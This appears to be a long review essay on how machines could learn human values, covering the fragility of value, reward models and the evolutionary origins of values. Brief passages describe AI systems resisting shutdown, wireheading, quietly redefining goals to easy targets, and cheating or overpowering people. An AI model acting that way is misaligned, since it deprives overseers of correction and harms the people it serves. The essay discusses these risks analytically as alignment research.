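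A machine can also work backwards from a choice to a value. If Miriam gives up an afternoon she values at 3 to get the vaccine, and avoiding flu is her only reason, then flu must be at least as bad as −20 for her, because 0.15 × 20 = 3. She may have other reasons, such as protecting her elderly father.

The machine must distinguish causes from correlations. People who catch flu easily may be keener on vaccines, so vaccinated people could have more flu than others even though the vaccine works. De Font-Reaulx therefore says that the probabilities should describe what would happen if somebody intervened to bring o about. The machine must also avoid counting the same benefit twice. A clinic appointment is valuable because it leads to vaccination, which is valuable because it prevents flu. Adding the appointment's effect on vaccination to its effect on flu would double its value.

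Unlike prediction from past choices, this approach can deal with events that have never happened. No asteroid has destroyed a modern city, but a machine can infer from people's desire to stay alive that they would not want this to happen. The machine also needs information about people's beliefs. De Font-Reaulx mentions a man who values smoking only because he thinks it hardly affects his health, and leaves open whether a machine should give the man what he wants or what he would want if he knew the health risks.

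### The values that have no further reason

The formula passes value from one outcome to another, but it can't create any. If every r is 0, every V is 0, however much the machine knows about vaccines. The machine has to learn the intrinsic values in some other way, and missing one can change its predictions.

Suppose Anna values losing Tom's friendship at −80 and thinks that informing on him would raise the chance of losing it from 10% to 60%. The Impact of informing is −80 × 0.5 = −40. Keeping quiet would wrong the buyer, which she values at −50. A machine given only these values will predict that she tells the buyer the truth. But suppose she also minds betraying a friend for its own sake, at −30. Then informing is worth −70 to her, and she keeps quiet.

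To find the missing −30, the machine needs a case in which she would lose nothing else by betraying Tom. If Tom had died before the buyer came asking, she could no longer lose his friendship by informing on him, so her reluctance would have to come from something else. That might be loyalty to Tom or sympathy for his widow, and the machine would need more cases to tell them apart.

De Font-Reaulx rejects the belief that human values are irreducibly complex. His argument supports rejecting it for derived values, which probably make up most of what people care about, but doesn't establish how many intrinsic values a machine still has to learn.

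### Predicting from other people

A machine could try to use statistics to infer the values it hasn't observed. Music services can predict whether a listener will like a band she has never heard from whether people with similar tastes liked it. Similarly, a machine with data on many people's values could estimate how much Anna values fairness from how much she values loyalty.

Suppose the two correlate at 0.6 across people, which is much higher than most of the correlations psychologists find between moral concerns. The square of 0.6 is 0.36, so knowing one value accounts for 36% of the variance in the other and leaves 64%. If both scores have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and Anna scores 70 for loyalty, the best guess for her fairness is

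50 + 0.6 × (70 − 50) = 62.

The standard deviation of the error is 10 × √0.64 = 8. If the scores follow a bell curve, there is about a 95% chance that her fairness is between 46 and 78. She could be anywhere from slightly less fair than average to one of the fairest people in the country. Without her loyalty score, the machine's range would have been 30 to 70, which is only a quarter wider. Halving the standard deviation of the error from 10 to 5 would require a correlation of about 0.87.

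Knowing a person's other values would improve a machine's estimate of one value if they added new information. Some AI systems describe each person's preferences with a few numbers, on the assumption that many preferences vary together. But the correlations describe people in familiar circumstances. De Font-Reaulx points out that many values depend on personal context, and that statistics don't help with outcomes that have no precedent. Correlations can also mislead the machine about why two values go together, since a correlation across people need not reflect anything the values share within one person.

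### Learning whom someone cares about

In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) combine the two approaches to explain how children learn to weigh one person's interests against another's, including those of people they have never met. A child can't learn a separate weight for everyone in the world, so they suppose that she learns how much weight adults give to six kinds of relationship: oneself, relatives, members of one's own group, people who return one's favours, members of a wider cooperative community, and everybody.

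In the model, a person adds up the welfare of everyone involved, multiplied by how much she cares about each of them:

U = (1 − k) × (own welfare) + k × (a₁ × first person's welfare + a₂ × second person's welfare + …).

Here k is how much she cares about others in general. Her concern for a particular person, a, is the sum of the weights for every relationship that applies to them, plus any special attachment. Suppose Anna gives a weight of 0.25 to relatives, 0.25 to people who return her favours and 0.1 to everybody. Leaving her other weights aside, her concern for Tom is 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35, and her concern for the buyer is 0.1. If her silence saves Tom from a loss of 10 and costs the buyer 20, she weighs 3.5 against 2 and keeps quiet. If it costs the buyer 40, she weighs 3.5 against 4 and tells the buyer. A machine given these weights could also predict how she would treat a newly discovered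 cousin.

The learner has to infer the weights from what people do. It uses Bayesian inference, which starts from prior probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in. The model is hierarchical, so it estimates individuals and groups together. It assumes that each person's weights vary around an average for their group, which makes one member's behavior evidence about the others too.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model on a simulated society of 20 people in two groups. The learner saw 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, mostly by its own relatives and group, and each decision involved a new combination of people and stakes. It quickly learned the weights of the people it saw most, but remained very uncertain about the other group. It was also slower and less accurate at identifying relationships based on returned favours, because they were rare. Anna's friendship with Tom would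 therefore be one of the harder things for it to detect.

The learner in this model generalises mainly from one person or situation to another, and hardly at all from one principle to another. For simplicity, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues kept the variation in each principle separate, so within a group the learner can't infer a person's concern for strangers from her extra concern for relatives, except that her weights must add up to one. They note that in some societies people who care more about relatives may also care more about their group, and that a fuller model could include this. But the machine would then be relying on correlations again, with the same limits.

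The model does allow love to change other values. The learner adjusts its principles to fit its attachments, so a learner who comes to love an outsider may start to care more about the outsider's whole group. If the outsider is also outside the cooperative community, only the principle that covers everybody can justify the learner's concern, so that principle gains weight. Hatred has the opposite effect. Affection for one person could plausibly widen a sense of fairness in this way, but the result comes from a simulation whose designers chose the principles and the rule for adjusting them. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar hierarchy to moral dilemmas and reports that it can describe an individual's values and a group's from limited data.

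### Is value fragile?

A machine that learns values by any of these methods will probably miss some. Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile, meaning that missing even one could be disastrous. A powerful machine that learned everything people value except variety might find the best possible experience and repeat it for them forever. If it missed the value of contact with reality, it might give everyone pleasant illusions. If it missed the value of consciousness, it might fill the world with flourishing creatures that felt nothing.

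The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this argument in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He cites Katja Grace's objection that these examples are rather special. A goal can differ slightly from ours in many ways, and most of them don't involve deleting consciousness. But Yudkowsky sometimes makes the broader claim that worth would fall rapidly if an exact definition of happiness changed in almost any direction.

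The closest thing to a formal argument Carlsmith has found is "extremal Goodhart", a version of the principle that a measure becomes less reliable when people aim at it. Two goals may agree closely on familiar options but diverge on extreme ones. For example, sweetness was a good guide to nutritious food until people learned to refine sugar.

An imperfect correlation between a machine's goal and ours is not enough to support the argument that pursuing the machine's goal would be disastrous. Suppose the two goals correlate at 0.6, and the machine finds an option five standard deviations above average by its own measure. If the relationship is the same at the extremes as in the middle, we should expect that option to be three standard deviations above average by ours, which would be excellent. Disaster follows only if the relationship does not hold at the extremes, and Carlsmith says that defenders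 of the argument need to explain much better when and why that happens.

He also thinks that the argument, taken at face value, counts against other people as well as machines. Some of his friends would be content with pleasant illusions. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about preventing suffering. They agree about most everyday matters, but with unlimited power classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might empty it. People might come to agree if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that still needs a defence. He believes many people would use such power to make a fairly good future. If he is right, small differences in values do not always lead to disaster, and we need to know which ones do.

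### What happens to a value left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a more exact answer for one kind of difference. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited, so the attributes can't all increase forever. The person gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of the attributes. The robot then gains by taking resources from the omitted attributes, and if it settles on a final state, those attributes are at their lowest possible level.

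The harm from leaving out a value depends on how the person's values combine. Suppose a machine has a budget of 10 to divide between Anna's friendships, her health and her privacy, which matter equally to her. If her welfare is the sum of the square roots of the three shares, an equal split gives 3 × √(10/3), or about 5.48. A machine that leaves out privacy gives 5 to each of the others, so her welfare is 2 × √5, or about 4.47, which is about 18% lower.

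If her welfare is instead the sum of the logarithms, the same mistake can lower it without limit, because the logarithm of a number falls toward negative infinity as the number approaches 0.

| Spent on privacy (the rest split equally) | Sum of square roots | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 3.33 | 5.48 | 3.61 |
| 0.01 | 4.57 | −1.39 |
| 0.0001 | 4.48 | −5.99 |
| 0 | 4.47 | falls without limit |

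Square roots suit pleasant things that people can do without, while logarithms suit things like air and water, where no amount of anything else makes up for having none.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that pursuing any incomplete goal will eventually make the person as badly off as we care to specify, if two conditions hold. The first is that, for any given level, the possible states at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result will be either impossible or worse than that level. The second is that at least one ignored attribute can fall low enough. The square-root example fails this second condition because privacy can't fall below 0, which still leaves Anna with 4.47. The logarithmic example meets both conditions if we measure each attribute by the logarithm of its share, which can fall without limit.

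Diminishing returns are one way to satisfy the first condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition holds if each attribute contributes separately to the total value, increasing any attribute takes at least some minimum amount of resources, and the benefit of putting more resources into an attribute shrinks towards zero as the person gets more of it. Many human concerns look like this. For example, a tenth friend usually adds less to a life than the first did.

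Getting a weight wrong is much less serious than leaving a value out. Suppose the machine knows all three of Anna's values but thinks friendship matters twice as much as each of the others. In the square-root case, it spends 6.67 on friendship and 1.67 on each of the others, and she loses about 6%. In the logarithmic case, it spends 5, 2.5 and 2.5, and the sum falls only from 3.61 to 3.44. This may explain part of Carlsmith's optimism about other people, because many disagreements between people are over how much something matters. But his friends who would settle for pleasant illusions give contact with reality no weight at all.

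The theorem also assumes that the robot keeps pursuing one fixed goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can do better if the robot leaves the attributes outside its goal unchanged. If Anna starts with 2 units of privacy and the robot divides only the other 8, the square roots add up to 5.41 and she loses about 1%. But the robot would have to avoid disturbing things nobody had told it about, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit is hard to arrange. People can also keep changing the goal as they notice what is getting worse. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

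### Derived values and values with a common cause

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, each attribute is a separate source of welfare. A value derived from another is safer to leave unstated. If Miriam wants the vaccine only to avoid flu, a machine that has learned how much she dislikes flu and how vaccines work will arrange her vaccination even if nobody mentions it. If a nasal spray turns out to be better, the machine will use that instead of the injection, and Miriam will lose nothing she cares about.

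A value that merely shares an evolutionary cause with another has no such protection. Suppose loyalty and fairness both spread because they helped people cooperate. A machine that has learned only Anna's fairness will act loyally for her only when loyalty is also fair, and it will side with the buyer against Tom whenever the buyer has the better claim. Teaching it how cooperation evolved might not prevent this, because Anna doesn't value loyalty as a means to fairness, or either of them as a means to what cooperation did for her ancestors.

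Values that began as means to something else and have since become independent are the easiest to misjudge. Suppose a machine has correctly worked out that Anna's affection for Tom grew because he smiled at her and gave her lifts. If it treats her affection as still dependent on those things, it will expect her to lose interest in him if he becomes bad-tempered and loses his licence, and it may introduce her to a more cheerful man with a car as a replacement. This is the reverse of the mistake at the airport, where the machine mistook a means for an end. To avoid both mistakes, it has to find out what Anna would still want even if it no longer led to anything else. It can't learn this from the history of the value, whether in her childhood or in her species.

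## Proposals to learn the source instead of the separate values

Several researchers have proposed giving machines something closer to the source of people's values and letting them work out the rest, instead of having them learn the values one at a time. The researchers disagree about whether that source is the emotions people share with other mammals, the brain's inborn social rewards, or the bargains people would strike with one another.

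### Mammalian emotions as a first guess

Sarma and Hay imagine a domestic robot that cooks for a family. The robot correctly works out that the family pet is nutritious and serves it for dinner, because nobody has told the robot that the family is attached to the pet. A robot that learned from the family's behaviour might avoid this mistake, but it would have to start with some assumption about what people want. If that assumption was bad enough, the robot could kill the pet before it had seen enough behaviour to correct the assumption.

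"Mammalian Value Systems" suggests starting from Panksepp's seven emotional systems. It describes human values as roughly a combination of mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. The machine starts with the mammalian values as a first guess, uses its own reasoning in place of human cognition, and is expected to work out the rest from what people do, write and film.

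A robot that starts with a good guess about people's values needs less evidence to learn them. Suppose it doesn't know whether a family keeps its rabbit as a companion or for food, and that everything it observes, such as a trip to the vet, is three times as likely if the rabbit is a companion. Starting from even odds, it needs five observations to be more than 99% sure, because five raise the odds to 243 to 1 and four raise them only to 81 to 1. If it starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of tenderness towards small furry animals, it needs only three. But on a farm where the family eats its rabbits, and the evidence for that is just as strong, the same starting odds mean the robot needs seven observations instead of five.

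Sarma and Hay also hope that a machine could use shared emotions to settle disputes. In their example, one friend wants to eat Indian food and the other Italian. If the first really wants spice and the second really wants noodles, a Thai restaurant suits them both. Some conflicts between cultures may have similar solutions. But shared values can also cause conflict, as when two brothers fight because they both want to run the family firm.

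Fairness has no system of its own among the seven, so the robot would have to derive Anna's concern for the buyer from something like CARE or RAGE, or learn it from scratch. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, divide values in a way that accommodates fairness better. They place a third category between mammalian rewards and the products of human thought, made up of rewards that humans have elaborated in their own way, such as those of group membership, storytelling and giving gifts. Loyalty and fairness seem to belong in this category, but it is the one we can learn least about from studies of other mammals. Sarma and colleagues also call the poor reproducibility of research in biology and psychology a key obstacle, and have started collecting suggestions for studies to repeat.

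It also matters whether the machine models these emotions in people or has them itself. Modeling rage in people will help it predict quarrels. A machine that has something like rage or fear itself might resist being switched off. Sarma and Hay describe a system that models human values, but they also describe one "constructed around a core mammalian goal structure", which sounds more like a machine that has the emotions itself.

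### Evolutionary psychology as a definition

In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Roger Dearnaley proposes that machines use evolutionary psychology to learn what people value. He defines human values as the evolved adaptations that shape which outcomes people prefer. Examples include the liking for flowers and mild weather, and for honesty and freedom within limits. He assumes that the machines are already aligned well enough to want to learn these values, and he expects them to do most of the research. He acknowledges that much of evolutionary psychology consists of plausible hypotheses that are hard to test, and that the machines would have to more or less complete the field.

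Dearnaley presents this as an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Under that proposal, a machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Dearnaley objects that nobody can tell whether this process would settle on a single answer.

Dearnaley acknowledges that his own definition doesn't give a single answer either. He claims that our evolved moral intuitions are only an approximate partial ordering, not a utility function, so they rank some pairs of outcomes and leave others unranked. For example, killing everybody is clearly wrong by these intuitions, but they don't settle how much individual freedom a society should give up for cohesion.

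Suppose a machine has to rank four futures. In one, humanity is extinct, and in the other three, society is unusually free, unusually equal or unusually close-knit. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible rankings. If the machine learns from our intuitions only that extinction is the worst, it could still adopt any of 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 rankings. With ten futures, 362,880 rankings would remain.

Dearnaley thinks this leaves people with plenty of good choices, which seems reasonable for whole societies. It helps Anna less, because nearly everyone agrees that loyalty and fairness both matter, but people's intuitions differ on questions like what she should tell the buyer.

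Commenters on the essay objected that people did not evolve to care about everyone. One argued that concern for all humanity is a late and strange development, so a machine that learns our values from evolutionary psychology is likely to end up with tribalism. Dearnaley replied that tribal thinking made sense on the savannah, but that we should now treat the whole species and its pets as the tribe, because we live in a world of eight billion people and nuclear-armed alliances. The commenter answered that technologically advanced tribes are destroying each other now. Dearnaley's advice may be good, but it comes from reasoning about survival and asks people to correct their evolved instinct.

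The wish to dominate others is also a human value, and a dangerous one to copy into a machine. Dearnaley wants the machine to serve human values without adopting all of them. For instance, an aligned machine would defend every human's right not to be killed without claiming that right for itself. He also separates what people want for themselves, such as other people's money, from the compromises that let them live together, such as not stealing it. This distinction handles theft better than dominance, because hierarchies can be part of the compromise. Curry and colleagues found respect for superiors among the values of many societies.

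Evolved values may also no longer suit our circumstances. Dearnaley expects the machines to ask whether they should let people eat themselves to death on sugar. He wants them to discuss with us what we would want if we knew more and thought faster, which is very close to Yudkowsky's proposal. When a commenter pointed out the resemblance, Dearnaley agreed that he had oversimplified by calling his idea an alternative.

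### Whether an origin can justify or discredit a value

Dearnaley describes what people value and leaves aside whether they are right to value it. A machine that learns where human values came from may still consider that question, because evolutionary debunking arguments use the origin of our values as a reason to doubt them.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate these arguments with a thought experiment inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true (one species of baobab is native to Australia), but you have lost your reason for holding it. Natural selection may have worked like the pill if it gave us whatever moral beliefs helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those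 beliefs were true.

This shows at least that we can't justify a value by pointing out that it evolved. Selection may have favoured a taste for revenge for much the same reasons it favoured gratitude. It is less clear that an evolutionary origin counts against a value. Some philosophers, including Sharon Street, think moral facts depend on people's attitudes. On that view, a different evolutionary history would simply have led to different moral facts. And Anna's affection for Tom isn't a belief about the world, so the argument may not apply to it.

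Dale and Saad are more concerned with how a machine would respond to such an argument. The philosopher François Jaquet argues that our preference for our own species is unjustified because it grew out of tribal instincts. A machine that accepted this might apply the same reasoning to other attachments with tribal roots, including people's concern for friends and family. It would then discard Anna's loyalty to Tom along with her prejudices against outsiders.

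Keeping these arguments from the machine would be difficult, because their premises are scattered across the texts it learns from. A capable machine might also notice the gap and conclude that people had hidden the arguments because the arguments were good. Dale and Saad would rather machines change their values too little in response to such arguments than too much. People can make an overdue change later, but a powerful machine that wrongly discards a value might do permanent damage.

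Dearnaley also makes a debunking argument. He thinks people are inclined to give machines moral consideration because, during our evolution, everything intelligent was also alive and had evolved interests. He considers it a mistake to extend this feeling to something people have built. One commenter replied that the suffering of any sentient being matters, regardless of evolution. Dale and Saad describe the opposite possibility, that cooperation among our ancestors left people with a bias against digital minds. Debunking arguments can therefore support either giving machines moral consideration or withholding it, depending on which feeling one explains away.

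As a safeguard, Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which acts only when most or all of its members agree. In their toy version, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a believer in strict duties and a defender of common sense. They receive invented evidence that people think early death is bad only because of how humans evolved. They then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly bigger budget, and a single vote against is enough to stop the killing.

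If each member has a 10% chance of being fooled, and the chances are independent, all three will be fooled in one case in a thousand (0.1³). But three copies of one model might well be fooled by the same argument, and at worst the chance that all three are fooled is still 10%. Dale and Saad add that the approach assumes doing nothing is fairly safe, which isn't true of a system driving a car on a motorway.

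### Building the social rewards

Steven Byrnes starts from the rewards that evolution built into the brain. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he suggests finding out how our social instincts work and possibly building similar ones into a machine that learns somewhat as a brain does. Given these rewards and something like an upbringing, the machine should come to care about people, as most children do. It would then have social motives of its own, not just a model of human values.

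The main obstacle, as Turner described, is that an inborn circuit can't be wired in advance to the neurons that will come to represent Tom. Byrnes outlined a possible solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). Simple inborn detectors respond to signs of other people, such as faces and voices. Part of the brain learns to predict when they will respond, and eventually just thinking of a person sets off the same signal. Imagining somebody in pain also causes a faint version of one's own reaction to pain. An inborn circuit that receives both signals could make the thought of Tom in pain unpleasant without having any concept of him.

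The same circuit could also produce spite. Byrnes suggests that its effect depends on whether the brain is treating the other person as a friend or an enemy. As a simple illustration, suppose that

reward = s × (how the other person feels),

where s is 0.5 for friends and −0.2 for enemies. If Tom's feelings drop to −10, Anna gets −5. If her enemy's feelings drop to −10, she gets +2. A machine with this circuit would be kind to people only as long as it went on treating them as friends. Its builders could make s positive for everybody, but they could then no longer point to human beings as evidence that the design works.

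In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a December 2025 talk, Millidge argues that copying the brain's reward system is the harder approach, because researchers would have to work out how dopamine and the basal ganglia produce motivation. Language models already have a good grasp of kindness, duty and justice because people have written so much about them. He adds that we mostly want machines to have our cooperative ideals, not the selfish motives people often act on. This is a strong point about understanding values, but a swindler can understand honesty very well without caring about it, and Byrnes is trying to explain what makes somebody care.

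Byrnes's approach does avoid one problem with trying to get human values by recreating the conditions in which they evolved, which is that similar selection pressures might not produce similar values a second time. Chimpanzees and bonobos shared an ancestor within roughly the last two million years, and both live in complex groups. But male chimpanzees sometimes band together to kill their neighbours, while neighbouring groups of bonobos often mix peacefully. A commenter on Millidge's talk imagined tool-using omnivores with social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Both legs are good for walking, and both sets of instincts could be equally good for survival, but each species might still find the other's idea of a good society horrible.

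Copying the circuits that selection produced in humans avoids this risk if the copy is accurate enough. Nobody knows how accurate the copy must be, or how much of an ordinary childhood the machine would need.

### Many simple goals blended into one

Some philosophers doubt that a machine could learn a final goal, because learning means correcting something against a further standard, and a final goal by definition has none. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, replies that a goal can start out vague and become more precise. His example is Scrooge in *A Christmas Carol*, who may have wanted to be happy all along and only discovered late in life that spreading cheer worked better than hoarding money.

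Petersen would give a machine a suitably vague goal by starting with many simple ones. He calls such a machine "miktotelic", from Greek words for a blended goal. If we want it to care about human happiness, we might reward it for smiles, laughter, contented sighs, ecstatic dancing, people's own reports that they are happy, certain results on brain scans, and an absence of coercion. A machine whose only goal was smiles could cover the planet with tiny smiling faces. One that had to balance all these signals might suspect that most of them had a common cause, and start investigating what it was.

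The result depends on how the signals are combined. Petersen illustrates the difficulty with made-up scores for the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's choice between jobs at Harvard and Columbia.

| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Simple sum | Weights 5, 3, 2 | Weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 61 | 69 |

The scores are the same, but Harvard wins with one set of weights and Columbia with the other. Petersen calls this the recipe problem. Cooks solve it by tasting and trying again, but he warns that we are unlikely to get a second attempt with a superintelligent machine.

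He expects the machine to refine its goal through coherence reasoning, which means adjusting its beliefs and goals until they fit together as well as possible. It could treat moral judgements the same way. If it started with several simple aversions, including one to violence, it might conclude that violence is sometimes justified, for example to stop something worse.

A machine free to adjust its goals could also cheat. Petersen discusses "wireheading", in which a machine feeds itself false signals of success. He also describes "thinkful wishing", in which it changes its goal to match whatever it already has. People do this when they decide the grapes they can't reach are probably sour. A machine still working out what happiness is might settle on a version that is easy to provide.

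Even an honest machine could find the wrong thing behind the signals. A drug that made people laugh, dance and declare themselves happy would account for many of the signals, and if they took it willingly there would be no coercion. If we gave the machine love, loyalty and fairness as its simple values, it might look for one thing behind all three that may not exist.

Petersen thinks evolution used roughly the same method when it gave people many separate rewards that together led enough of them to reproduce. This precedent is also a warning, because people can use contraception to get some of those rewards without reproducing. He accepts that we would have to do at least as well as natural selection did.

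### A bargaining principle

A blend of goals doesn't settle what a machine should do when the people it serves want different things. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) start from such disagreements in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. Instead of a list of values, they give the machine the principle that it should do what the people affected would agree to under the right conditions. Working out such agreements takes a lot of time and effort, so they also give it shortcuts for estimating them. A "resource-rational" machine uses more of its limited time and computing power on a decision when the extra accuracy is worth it.

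Suppose a machine manages the queue in a busy pharmacy. The usual rule is that people wait their turn. A woman facing a 20-minute wait only wants to know whether her medicine has arrived, which would take half a minute to check. If she goes first, the ten people ahead of her wait five minutes longer in total. Any of them might be in her position next week, so they would probably all agree to let her ask.

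The machine shouldn't work through every case like this. Suppose the usual rule gives the wrong answer once in 50 cases, and each mistake does 10 units of harm. Following the rule then does 0.2 units of harm per case on average. If the effort of working out the agreement counts as 1 unit of harm, the machine should stick to the rule. If each mistake does 1,000 units of harm, the average rises to 20 per case, and the machine should work out the agreement.

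This approach resembles the theory of André and colleagues, in which human moral judgement approximates a bargain. If they are right about people, the machine would be using the source of fairness and loyalty directly, and could apply it to situations no rule was written for. Tribalism is also less of a threat, because the bargain includes outsiders whenever a decision affects them.

But the machine can't work out a bargain without knowing what each person stands to gain or lose. To judge what Anna and the buyer would agree to, it needs to know how much she cares about Tom. So the machine can use the bargaining principle to combine people's values, but it still has to learn those values.

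The machine also needs a definition of "the right conditions". Otherwise it might treat the starving labourer's agreement with the landowner as fair. We can require that nobody bargains from desperation, but that relies on an idea of fairness we had before any bargaining began. Infants and animals can't bargain for themselves, so somebody has to decide whether they count and who speaks for them.

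### Whether competition would produce the same values

If cooperative values are good solutions to problems that any group of competitors faces, machines might develop them without our help. Millidge thinks a society of many competing AI systems could arrive at values similar to ours, and perhaps even at something like liberalism. He answers the common fear that such competition would eliminate everything except the drive to gain resources and reproduce by pointing out that human values themselves came out of fierce competition. A group that cooperates can defeat individuals who fight alone, so selection favours friendship and anger at those who cheat. Cultures then turn these feelings into ideals such as justice and honour.

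He doesn't expect this to happen everywhere, and lists six conditions for it. The parties must have roughly equal power and something to gain from each other. They must be able to remember past dealings and build reputations, communicate well, and have ways to prevent cheating. Their computing power must also be limited, because a machine that could always work out exactly when stealing would benefit it wouldn't need a rule like "Thou shalt not steal."

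Millidge mainly asks whether these conditions would hold among machines. They look much weaker between people and machines that are far more capable.

| Condition | Among similar machines | Between people and far more capable machines |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Possible | No |
| Something to gain from each other | Likely | Only while people offer something machines can't get more cheaply |
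| Repeated dealings and reputation | Likely | Dealings may continue, but people's opinion may not matter much |
| Good communication | Very good | Slow on the human side |
| Ways to prevent cheating | Machines may be able to read each other's thoughts | People may not notice that machines are cheating them |
| Limited computation | Uncertain | Machines may be able to work out when cheating people pays |

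Repeated dealings can't make cooperation worthwhile when one side has too little to offer. In the model of reciprocity, returning favours is worthwhile only if wb > c, where w is the chance that the two sides meet again, b is the value of the help received and c is what the helper gives up. Suppose a machine gives up 1 unit to help people, and technical progress has reduced the value of their help to 0.5. Cooperation then isn't worthwhile for the machine even if the two sides are certain to meet again (w = 1).

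Machines could trust and feel affection for each other without extending either to people. A machine's concern for its reputation with other machines may not protect people either, since farmers who slaughter their cattle don't get a reputation for cheating other farmers. A commenter on Millidge's talk made a similar point about companies, saying that they have reputations and keep agreements with each other, but a world containing only companies would be a dead one.

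Millidge notes that the most powerful machine may still be weaker than all the others combined. If most machines are well aligned, they have a strong reason to unite against one that isn't. He therefore suggests aligning as many as possible, and connecting human brains to machines so that people can take part in their society. This is a sensible hope, but the first suggestion depends on having some other method of aligning machines. Dearnaley thinks an alliance with unaligned machines could work while they are about as capable as we are. Once they are much more capable, he expects them to outmanoeuvre us, and thinks the best we could hope for is to become their domesticated animals.

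Millidge includes love among the values that come from cooperation and reciprocity. But if love began with parental care, it evolved between very unequal parties. A newborn has no power or reputation, and its mother looks after it without expecting favours in return. People dealing with far more capable machines would be more like the baby than like a trading partner. Mothers evolved to care for babies because babies carry their genes, and competition among machines would give the machines no comparable reason to care for us.

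## What reward models and language models show about the structure of values

Developers already train machines on human values without copying our drives or waiting for machines to compete. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of human writing. Its developers then train it on people's choices between answers. Researchers can change one part of such a system and measure what happens to the rest, which is very hard to do with people.

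### From choices to scores

A reward model is a program that scores answers by how much people would like them. To train one, developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. The model converts scores into probabilities with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the chance that someone prefers the first is

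1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives it 88%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%.

Training compares these probabilities with people's choices. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. If the first answer scores 1 point higher than the second, the penalty is 0.31 when the person chooses the first and 1.31 when the person chooses the second. The training program adjusts the scoring rule to minimize the total penalty. Developers can then use the scores as rewards to train a language model to write answers that score well.

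Only the differences between scores count, so adding 100 to every score would leave the probabilities the same. A reward model can therefore learn that people prefer one apology to another without learning whether they would accept either.

The reward model also gives each answer a single score for everybody. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% a long one. The model fits these preferences best by scoring the short answer 0.41 higher, which corresponds to a 60% probability that a person prefers it. It will then predict the wrong choice for the 40% who prefer the long answer.

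### How many components preferences need

To handle such disagreements, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, split the score into components that everyone shares and give each person their own weights:

person's score = w₁ × (component 1) + w₂ × (component 2) + …

The weights can't be negative and add up to 1. Suppose the components are warmth and accuracy. One answer scores 4 for warmth and 1 for accuracy, and another scores 1 and 3. If Anna weights the two components equally, the answers are worth 2.5 and 2 to her, and she has a 62% chance of choosing the warm one. If Tom gives warmth 0.2 and accuracy 0.8, the answers are worth 1.6 and 2.6 to him, and his chance of choosing the warm one is 27%. For a new person, the program keeps the components and learns only the weights, which takes far fewer comparisons than learning a whole scoring rule.

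Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, pool everyone's choices between pairs of answers. A language model represents each answer internally as a list of a few thousand numbers. For every pair, they subtract the rejected answer's list from the chosen answer's list, then find the directions in which these differences vary most. Each direction serves as a component, and a handful of examples of a particular kind, such as humour, is enough to set the components' weights for that kind.

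| Study | Test | Components | Accuracy with one score for all | Accuracy with components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | Chatbot conversations, 643 new people | 2 to 50 tried | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Bose and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts, 20 new people | 2 to 50 tried | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Luo and colleagues | Chat, safety and reasoning | 100 | 73.3% | 81.4% |
| Luo and colleagues | Five qualities, such as humour and scientific rigour | 100 | 71.4% | 90.0% |

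The gains are real, but they are weaker evidence about the number of human values than they seem. In the Reddit test, Bose and colleagues first learned the components from 100 comparisons by each of 20 other people. When they used 150 comparisons per person instead, the single score improved to 64.3% and the components only to 66.7%, so the components' advantage shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4.

In the test with chatbot conversations, the program had only about four comparisons from each new person. Four choices between two answers have 2⁴ = 16 possible outcomes, so a given set of four questions can sort people into at most 16 types. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises methods of this kind for estimating one exact set of weights per person and ignoring how uncertain they are.

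Luo and colleagues trained on 550,000 comparisons, some of which came from GPT models. They also tried 100 random directions. With the smaller of their two reward models, the best random directions reached 78.7% and 84.8% on the two tests, about 70% of the improvement. Much of the benefit with that model came from having many directions to mix, whatever they represented. Random directions helped less with the larger model.

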